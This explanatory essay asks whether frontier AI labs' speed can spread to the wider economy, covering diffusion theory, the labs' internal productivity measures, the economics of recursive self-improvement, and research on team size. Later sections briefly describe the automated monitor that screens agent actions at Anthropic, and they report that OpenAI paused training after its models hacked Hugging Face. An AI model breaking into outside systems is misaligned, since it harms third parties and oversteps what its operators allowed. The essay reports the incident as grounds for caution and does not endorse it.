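# Can the speed of frontier AI labs carry over to the wider world economy?

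## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Small groups of highly selected people build these models, release new versions every few months, and use each version to help make the next. Economists, technologists and the labs' own executives disagree about how much of that pace ordinary firms, public institutions and whole countries could match. The answer matters financially to the labs. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in February 2026, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explained that a lab has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. He said a lab that bought computing power on the assumption of a trillion dollars in revenue would go bankrupt if the revenue came a year late.

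People inside frontier AI labs see rapid progress every day. Amodei called the productivity gain from AI tools at Anthropic "really unambiguous" and said that some of its engineers no longer write any code. But he guessed that coding models made the work as a whole only perhaps 15 to 20 per cent faster, up from about 5 per cent six months earlier, though he has a commercial interest because he sells the tools. That is a speed-up factor (how many times faster people finish a piece of work with AI than without it) of about 1.15 to 1.2, and he expected it to keep rising.

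Critics say that people in Amodei's position project what they see onto a world that works differently. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made this argument in a conversation that Patel recorded at the Progress Conference in 2024 and published in January 2025. Cowen said that people in the San Francisco Bay Area were on average the smartest and most ambitious he had ever met, but that a side effect was that "people here overvalue intelligence" and base their picture of the world on it mattering much more than it does. His complaint was about their forecasts, and he did not want them to think like officials in Washington. If everyone thought as people do there, he said, growth would stop. He even suggested that engineers are better off not knowing about diminishing returns, since the ignorance feeds their ambition.

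Cowen offered the remark as an impression rather than a finding, but he gave two reasons for it. Much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, though the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce. Among workers, he added, a higher IQ brings surprisingly little extra pay. The water example shows that intelligence is sometimes not what is missing. The pay evidence is weaker support because it compares people with one another, while the labs are talking about machines that could run in millions of copies. Cowen (2025) anticipated this objection in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* and replied that a very clever machine still gains little wherever it has to work with people.

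He also proposed trusting AI researchers on what the technology will be able to do, and people who study the spread of technologies on how fast it will spread. This rule is sensible as long as the two questions are separate, but someone at a lab could argue that they aren't, because a capable enough model might help to install itself.

### What it would mean for the pace to generalise

Someone who says the labs' speed will generalise may mean that other organisations will get the same speed-up from the same tools. They may mean that other organisations can copy how the labs work, including their small teams, short cycles and hiring. Or they may mean that the labs' progress will raise growth across the economy, whatever happens inside any particular firm. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true while another is false.

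Suppose two law firms on opposite sides of a commercial dispute buy the tools that the labs use, and both now draft their briefs twice as fast. If each firm spends the time it saves on filing twice as many motions, the dispute ends no sooner and the country is no richer, even though the tools worked. Both firms still bill by the hour and send every decision through a committee of partners, so neither has copied how a lab works. Now suppose that one of them does copy it. It splits into teams of four, lets each team run its own cases, and gets faster without any AI, but one faster law firm has no visible effect on national growth. Or suppose that lawyers find AI useless, while a lab's model helps engineers elsewhere design a much cheaper battery. Then growth rises, and the law firm benefits along with everyone else without having sped up or reorganised.

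The duelling firms are invented, but the mechanism may be common. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue that competition in legal services and scientific research is strong enough to turn AI's productivity gains into arms races of little value to society.

Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Trials that time workers with and without a tool can help show whether the speed-up carries over. Evidence on whether the labs' methods carry over has to come from how organisations that tried to copy them fared. National accounts provide evidence about growth, but a very large gain in a small industry might barely show up in them.

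### Productivity and general-purpose technologies

Productivity means output per hour of human work, unless someone specifies another input. Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps without a human directing each one. When agents produce something useful on their own, that output counts as higher productivity for the people who remain on the job.

Output per hour is easy to confuse with how much of the work AI does. In the February 2026 interview, Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's instructions into machine code, already write all the lines of software in a sense, so counting lines is a poor way to measure productivity. Amodei agreed. He had predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within months, and he said this had come true at Anthropic and some other places, but he called it a very weak criterion. He listed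 progressively harder ones, in which AI writes all of the code, then does 90 per cent of everything software engineers do today, including the testing and the memos, and then does all of it. Even then, he thought, engineers could still have work, because new tasks would appear at a higher level. A firm could meet several of these criteria before its output per hour changed much.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is useful in most industries but delivers its full benefits only after they reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor classify AI as one, which implies a delay before its full benefits arrive. Cowen notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, although he expects AI to spread faster. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares AI to the internet. Most knowledge work now uses the internet, but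 the change took a few decades and had a small effect on productivity.

Whether AI belongs in the class depends on the second half of the definition. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's work, raises the possibility that AI will be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs. Employers had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. If AI doesn't require this, electricity is a poor guide to its timing.

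### From invention to diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay that gave the newsletter its name, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI methods, AI applications and AI adoption each move on their own timescale. They take this outline from the classic theory of how innovations spread. A commentary in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review each other's work, illustrates it with an example from law. A company that creates a new language model has made an invention. A company that builds a better legal research tool on that model has developed a product. When many law firms adopt the tool, that is diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of the economy, including the changes in work needed to profit from it.

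Narayanan and Kapoor further divide diffusion into adoption, when a person or an organisation starts to use the technology, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and habits then change to suit it. Narayanan's slides give an example, a way of measuring and some speed limits for each stage.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention (methods and capabilities) | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding of researchers around the same ideas |
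| Product development | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The distinction between the last two rows matters because one person can quickly decide to adopt a chatbot, while adaptation usually needs many people to agree, and sometimes they never do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it have become clear.

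The measures in the table also capture different things. Amodei often cites Anthropic's revenue, which by his account grew about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. That growth is striking evidence of adoption, but revenue measures what customers pay. To learn whether they have adapted, we would have to look at their own output.

Slow adoption also holds back invention, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, because inventors often need lessons that only real use can supply. Second Thoughts illustrates this with two systems. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player in history after about three hours of training. Waymo's self-driving cars build on some twenty years of work, because engineers had to test each stage in painstaking trials on real roads. Work that gets its feedback inside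 a computer can move at AlphaZero's pace. Believers in rapid progress say that writing software is largely work of this kind. If they are right, the labs' main activity is unusually well suited to speed and unrepresentative of the wider economy. Some of them add that an AI that became superhuman at coding would have picked up general skills along the way and would then need less feedback from other fields.

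Deployment also differs from adoption. A lab deploys a capability by making it available, which it can do for hundreds of millions of people in a day. Adoption is the use those people then make of it. In August 2024, according to a study that Narayanan cites, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it figured in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The same source put the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. These figures are two years old and shouldn't be read as current, but the gap between the number of users and the number of hours is what to look for in newer data.

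Narayanan and Kapoor give a starker example, though it may not fully support their argument. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the right kind of model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. So at least part of the delay came from an awkward product rather than slow-changing habits, and OpenAI removed that part with a single release. A product release can't remove delays that come from law or from the structure of a firm.

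Instant deployment also helps to explain why people inside and outside the labs describe the same events so differently. Households adopted the internet gradually in the 1990s, as computers got cheaper and websites multiplied, and many people had practised at work or at a friend's house before they bought anything. Each new AI capability reaches everyone at once, so everyone has to decide at the same time whether to bother with it. Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the resulting sense of a tidal wave as a cognitive bias. They now think the pressure to decide is real, even if most people decide against using the new capability and diffusion as a whole has become only slightly faster.

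### The main positions

Everyone in this debate expects AI to change a great deal eventually, but they disagree about what will delay the change and for how long. Cowen expects slow diffusion, and he insists that this has nothing to do with pessimism about the models. He argues that the stronger AI gets, the more some other input becomes the bottleneck, meaning the input that limits total output when everything else improves. In May 2026 he still guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, according to a talk summary in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the large effects to take decades, because the main obstacles lie outside the models and will remain even as the models improve. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

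Amodei expects diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, to be faster than for any earlier technology but not instant. He describes two steep curves, one for what the models can do and another, slightly behind it, for their diffusion. He allows one or two years, perhaps as many as five, between the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" and trillions of dollars in revenue.

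In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) suspects that people often cite slow diffusion to excuse what AI models cannot yet do. He headed one section "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities", using internet slang for a comforting excuse. The missing capability that matters most to him is learning on the job. He has tried for years to hand simple text tasks to language models, but he still hires people for them because people get better with feedback. He nevertheless calls himself "explosively bullish" about the long term and expects AI that learns as people do within a decade or two.

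## How fast the frontier labs work, and why

In February 2026, Amodei guessed that coding models had sped up Anthropic's whole process of making a model by 15 to 20 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published internal figures, most of them far more dramatic, which outsiders can't yet check. The figures measure different things, and hardly any measure how fast a lab makes progress.

### What the labs measure

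Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its code written by its AI model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), that share was above 80 per cent in May 2026, up from low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure covers lines that engineers accepted into the company's codebase. Anthropic's leaders have quoted 90 per cent or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. Some of the remaining lines came from automatic generators rather than people, so 80 per cent is probably a fair or even a low estimate of Claude's share.

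Output per person comes closer to measuring productivity. The number of lines of code that an Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, once Claude could run code as well as suggest it. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times what it had been in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity but not quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined what the eightfold rise implies for research. He concludes that if a line of code today is as good and as terse as a line was before 2025, every standard economic model he tried implies that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done. Others at METR disagree with him, and his condition is a big assumption, because engineers who use agents don't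 have to type every line and so have less reason to keep programs short.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated getting about four times as much done with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. People are bad at answering such questions, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised this problem about similar evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

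Some of the work people do with Claude has no earlier equivalent. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. This is an enormous speed-up only if the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic had left them undone until then, which suggests they were not worth that much.

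Anthropic gives every model it releases the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left. Comparing models on the same code is more reliable, and it shows that within a year Claude became far better at improving a program when someone else had set the goal and a computer could score each attempt.

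In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), the index rates research and development work on a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI, to level 5, with no human in the loop. At level 3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

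Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), the company admits that the field has no standard method for such ratings and that letting AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The jump from 1 to 26 per cent may also partly reflect where the threshold lies. A task goes from level 3 to level 4 when it moves from close direction to loose supervision, even if the person responsible for it saves only a little more time than before.

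OpenAI says that in September it reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart of the daily cost of coding agents for its median researcher, which rose from about $50 in April to $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. At $600 a working day, a researcher's agents cost about $150,000 a year, which would pay for another employee at most companies. OpenAI presumably thinks it gets something in return, but the spending figures don't measure how much.

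### Whether the labs have sped up

These gains are surprisingly hard to find in the pace at which the models improve. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. It had also estimated that AI would double overall progress only if the gain to its staff were roughly ten times what it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes that estimate. Its author guesses that a lab whose staff worked five times faster would already progress twice as fast. If so, a real fourfold gain would take Anthropic most of the way to a doubling, so the author considers the staff poll very alarming if true.

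Models did start to improve faster, but too early for coding agents to be the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began to grow 90 per cent faster. The coding agent Claude Code came out ten months later. The change roughly coincided with the rise of thinking models and with the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets.

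Progress may have accelerated again in 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026), a forum post on Mythos Preview, discusses Anthropic's estimates of its own trend on the same index. Growth became 1.86 times as fast if the trend changed with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it changed with Opus 4.6. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the larger estimate depends on a single jump, which could have come from a bigger training run as easily as from faster researchers.

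Anthropic's account of its own work suggests why faster staff may not lead to much faster progress. Claude can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals, so people still have to decide which experiments are worth running.

### Computing power and better methods

When a lab improves quickly while buying more chips, much of its speed may come from the chips. To separate their effect from that of better methods, researchers write T for the computing power used to train a model and A for the efficiency of the methods. If A doubles, a lab can reach the same capability with half the computing power. Capability depends roughly on the product A × T, called effective compute.

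*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. One estimate is that methods improve threefold a year in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Estimates of improvement across the whole process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year.

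Because A and T multiply, their contributions add in logarithms. If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, computing power accounts for about 58 per cent of the growth in effective compute and methods for about 42 per cent. If methods improve tenfold, the shares are about 40 and 60 per cent. Each has therefore supplied roughly half. Nobody outside the labs can estimate the shares much more precisely, because data on the computing power used for individual models has been scarce since 2024.

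Even this split probably overstates what better methods could have achieved alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that pretraining methods improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the best ideas help only in very large training runs, so if a lab stopped buying chips, its researchers' new ideas might help less and less. The growing supply of chips may also partly explain this pattern, because researchers who expect to have more chips next year have every reason to look for methods that need them.

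Finding better methods takes chips too. By one estimate, experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10 per cent. Whether cleverer researchers (or AI systems in their place) could manage with fewer experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

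The labs have added people almost as quickly. Total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, whatever the size of the teams inside them. An older estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. So the labs' record shows what talented people can do when their numbers and equipment multiply every year, but not how fast the same people would go with a fixed budget.

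Ordinary companies could copy some of the labs' working methods, but spending across a whole economy can't grow as fast as the labs' spending does. Spending that starts at a thousandth of national income and triples every year would take up all of it in a little over six years. A lab can grow like this for a while because it starts small and investors fund it in expectation of later revenue. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a buyer whose holdings grow faster is taking a bigger share of the total, and not every buyer can do that at once.

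The labs still have some room to grow, since in May 2026 they did not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But Epoch also estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Another limit is local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

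Other organisations can still use what the labs build. A hospital that rents a model benefits from the training run without buying the chips. But its staff, beds and equipment will not triple next year, so it will experience progress quite differently from a lab, even if it uses the same model.

### Whether the progress feeds itself

The labs hope to get more from the people and chips they have, because a better model can help find better methods for building the next one. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement, though METR points out that some people use the term for any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential or that needs no humans. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a lab stopped adding people and chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

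Their basic model contains two feedback loops. The first, from earlier work by the economist Charles Jones, exists in any field of research. Existing methods can make new ones easier to find, or harder if the easy discoveries have already been made. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that steady progress takes ever more research effort. AI adds a second loop, in which better methods produce more capable models, which in turn find better methods.

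We measure the strength of each link in a loop as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. We multiply the elasticities along a loop to get its overall strength. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1 per cent improvement in methods raises the rate of discovery by more than 1 per cent once both loops have had their effect.

To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

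r × u × c > 1

Here r, the return to research, is how fast methods improve relative to the growth in research effort. They assume that methods and effort both triple each year, so r is 1. c is how strongly capability responds to better methods. A doubling of efficiency goes with about 4.5 more points on Epoch's index, which makes c about 6.5 in the units of the formula. u is the extra research effort that a lab gets from one more point on the index. There is almost no direct evidence on u, so they solve for it. It has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

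Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 per cent to meet the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the gain over the sixteen points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code, and Opus 4.8. When 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not established that AI helped engineers at all. If the staff poll is right and the gain had reached fourfold by Opus 4.8, it comes to about 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been roughly tenfold.

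They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. This conclusion could be wrong in either direction. The 9 per cent may be too high, because the poll results are probably inflated and because researchers' work is only one input to research. But it is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the most recent points may have been worth much more than the early ones.

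The 15 per cent threshold depends on r, which is just as uncertain. If methods improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, r roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which by the same arithmetic Anthropic would already have passed. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before but methods are not improving much faster, r is below 1 and the threshold is above 15 per cent. In METR's summary, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

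We also can't settle the matter by watching how fast AI models improve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a different model with a similar condition, a reproduction number that must exceed 1, as in an epidemic. In that model, progress can be rapid without feeding itself, and it can start to feed itself before anyone sees an acceleration. The labs' present speed and the absence of a visible doubling are therefore both weak evidence about whether the loop has closed.

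Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities, and this distinction matters most for the wider economy. The loop needs only models that are good at finding better methods, and those models might be no better than their predecessors at running a warehouse. In that case the labs would speed up while economic growth hardly changed. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, especially in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check.

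A narrow acceleration might also be brief. If training involves two processes and AI speeds up only one, the other soon takes up nearly all the time. Some improvements have a ceiling. For example, code that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which full automation of software research leads within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes explosive. But the simulation also assumes 5 per cent automation in other sectors and that higher economic output pays for more research, so even here AI has to be of some use outside the labs' own work.

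### Why AI research is easy to speed up

How much of the labs' experience carries over depends on how similar other work is to theirs. Several features of AI research make it unusually well suited to AI tools, and Patel pressed Amodei on most of them in their February interview.

In much of AI research, a computer can score the result. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 worth of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The score was also only a stand-in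 for what the researchers wanted to know, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Amodei told Patel that he was most confident about tasks with verifiable results. Patel took this as a hint that the models don't generalise, because people get better at tasks whether or not the results can be verified. Amodei answered that skills already carry over substantially from verifiable tasks to others, and that he had only a little doubt about work such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

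Anthropic's own tests partly support Patel's doubt. The company picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It asked models for a better next step and had another copy of Claude judge the answers. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time, as Anthropic reports in a footnote.

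Software also comes with a written record, the codebase, from which both a new programmer and a model can learn a great deal. Patel suggested that coding had advanced so fast because the codebase serves as a memory outside the model, and he doubted that many other jobs have one. Amodei replied that if a model can read the codebase and then do the job, it has learned in one sitting what takes a new engineer six months. He seldom hears complaints that Claude lacks experience of the company.

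This is a good answer for programming, but it doesn't cover work where nobody has written things down. Patel's example was his video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei expected a future agent to study earlier interviews, past edits and online reactions, and to ask Patel and his staff questions. He guessed that this was one to three years away. That seems plausible for a podcast, which publishes almost everything it makes, but less so for work that depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people can't fully write down.

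At a lab, the people who build the tools also use them. They notice what fails, they can fix it, and nobody has to persuade them to try a new version. Amodei contrasted this with a large food company, which adopts Claude Code many months later than a start-up because it has to get legal and security approval, justify the cost to its leaders and plan a rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers.

Patel doubted that users are good judges of their own productivity. He cited a trial in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but were about 20 per cent slower, though the trial used models from early 2025. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself and saw the result in every model launch. This reply is not very convincing, because a launch also reflects the extra chips and people. Patel then asked why the lab with the best coding model doesn't pull away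 from the others, when the leading labs swap places every few months.

Amodei had a better response to this. He said the earlier speed-up of 5 per cent had been too small to notice among the other differences between labs, and the advantage was only now starting to grow. He added that some competitors probably use Anthropic's models too, in which case the tools could be speeding up every lab without changing their order. His explanation is coherent, but it also means that we can't test it by comparing the labs' progress.

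Labs can usually act on a result without outside approval. A better training method needs no clinical trial or planning permission, and internal approval can be very quick. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent took it, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and passed only about 50 cases a week to people, a level of human review that few banks or hospitals would accept.

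Patel was doubtful here too, and asked where all the new software was if software is now so easy to produce. Amodei agreed that there was friction, such as having to change security permissions and rewrite old programs, but he expected only a short delay. The labs have friction of their own. Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. The company has responded in part with an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. A lab can remove such a bottleneck itself because it controls every step of the process, whereas a software supplier can't rewrite its customer's security rules.

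Safety problems can also interrupt a lab's work. In early September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, 2026). Later that month, Amodei called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also urged a slower pace but argued that AI companies would manage it safely on their own. President Donald Trump rejected the idea of new rules.

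Even a short pause noticeably delays a company that releases a model every few months, and OpenAI's reason for pausing may well come up again. When agents only rewrote training code, their mistakes wasted little more than computing time. Labs whose agents can break into another company's systems have the same reasons for caution that banks and hospitals have long had.

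## Small teams inside and outside the labs

Few organisations can triple their stock of chips every year, but any organisation could copy the labs' habit of giving work to small teams, which would cost much less. Whether it would help depends on why small teams are fast and how much of that speed they would keep outside a lab.

### Why small teams can move faster

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. In a group of n people, each person can talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

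n(n − 1) / 2

A team of 8 has 28 pairs of people who might need to keep each other informed, and a department of 200 has 19,900. The department has 25 times as many people but about 710 times as many pairs.

In practice nobody in the department talks to all 199 others, because companies divide people into teams. Suppose the 200 work in 25 teams of 8, and only the team leaders talk to anyone outside their own team. Then there are 700 pairs inside the teams and 300 pairs of leaders. The total of 1,000 is about a twentieth of the number without teams. The drawback is that a question from one engineer to another may have to pass through two leaders. The arrangement also works only if the teams can do their work separately, and two teams that keep changing the same piece of software have to talk to each other.

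Small teams usually need fewer approvals too. If five people have to approve a change in turn, and each takes two days and independently approves it nine times out of ten, the change takes ten days and has a 59 per cent chance of getting through without an objection. In a team of eight where one person has the authority to decide, the same decision might take an afternoon. The members have mostly followed the same discussions, so nobody has to write a long document explaining the problem. But some of those five approvals may be there for a good reason, and a team that never consults a lawyer will sometimes run into legal problems later.

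OpenAI and Anthropic now each employ thousands of people and have been growing fast. When a company triples its staff, the number of possible pairs of colleagues grows about ninefold. Even the 130 research staff whom Anthropic polled about their productivity could form 8,385 pairs. Reliable counts of the people behind any one current model are hard to find, and would depend on whether they included those who prepare the data, run the chips and test for safety. The labs' small teams work inside large companies, which supply their computing power, legal advice and money. A start-up of eight people has the same 28 possible pairs as a lab team of eight, but has to get those things elsewhere.

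### Whether small teams do more original work

Most of the large-scale evidence on team size comes from science. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published the final version in 2019, and the finding became one of the best known about teams.

They used a measure called the disruption index. For each paper, they counted the later papers that cite it but none of its references (N_F), those that cite both it and at least one of its references (N_B), and those that cite only the references (N_R). The index is

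D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

If 50 later papers cite only the paper itself, 20 cite it together with its references and 30 cite only the references, D is 0.3. A score near 1 suggests that the paper displaced the work it built on, while a score near −1 suggests that it developed that work.

As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72 per cent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Some of this reflects the kind of work small teams choose. Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists' work in smaller and larger teams, allowing for subject, and found that nearly two thirds of the effect remained.

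The study links small teams to disruption, but its evidence suggests they are slower. Their work drew on older, less popular ideas and took longer to attract attention. The link to disruption was also inconsistent in engineering and computing, perhaps because the database covered only journals and those fields publish mainly at conferences. AI researchers also publish mainly at conferences, so the evidence on papers is weakest in the field closest to the labs.

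Critics have since attacked the measure itself. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) points out that scores bunch so tightly around zero that a large change in rank can reflect a tiny change in the score. With controls for the general growth in citations, disruption rose with team size, but by only 0.09 standard deviations between 2 authors and 25. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that the original result holds under such controls. They also said that critics who count only five years of citations miss small teams' success, which can take a decade or more.

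The dispute resumed in October 2026. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, examined 47 million papers and attributed the result to the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more references, so later papers that cite their work are more likely to cite one of those references too, which lowers D. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors, disruption rose with team size. This may overcorrect, though. A later paper that cites both the original paper and a deleted reference can now be counted as citing only the original, and larger teams' papers lost the most references.

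Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and takes the average. The index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Across six collections of breakthroughs, a recognised paper scored higher than an ordinary one at least 94 per cent of the time.

*Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) responds with the example of a Nobel-winning paper that extended an earlier experiment from rubidium atoms to sodium. The original index gives the paper −0.55, as expected for work that develops a discovery, while the new index gives it +0.61. Because a reference can pull the new score below zero only if it has more than half as many citations as the paper itself, a famous paper gets a positive score against nearly every obscure work it cites. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the original index classed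 as developing earlier work, the new one classed 106 as disruptive.

This objection seems right to the extent that prizes reward both kinds of work, so an index can be good at identifying prize winners without distinguishing between the two kinds. But it doesn't fully support the original claim. Lin and colleagues show that among papers with equally long reference lists, teams are more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work. This is a narrower finding than that small teams produce disruptive work.

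Better data may not end the argument. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) shows that the right analysis depends on why large teams cite more. If they cite more because of how they work, long reference lists are part of the effect of team size, and controlling for them hides some of that effect. If lists have grown for unrelated reasons, failing to control for them biases the result. Much of the dispute also concerns the difference between one author and ten, both of which are small by company standards. The Nobel-winning papers in Huang and Xie's data had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for comparable papers. So a manager with a department of 200 could reasonably split it up to reduce meetings, but has no good reason to expect more original ideas.

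### Companies that start small and stay small

AI-native firms, built around AI from the start, offer a more direct test of the small team outside the labs. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) studies start-ups that went through Y Combinator's funding and advice programme between 2020 and 2024, along with other American start-ups that raised their first venture capital in those years.

*The rise of the AI native firm*, a summary of the study, reports that 990 of 2,891 Y Combinator companies had labelled themselves as AI start-ups. The researchers found workforce records for 77 per cent of all the companies, then compared AI start-ups with other companies from the same industry and cohort. For the wider sample, they used software to classify firms by their descriptions.

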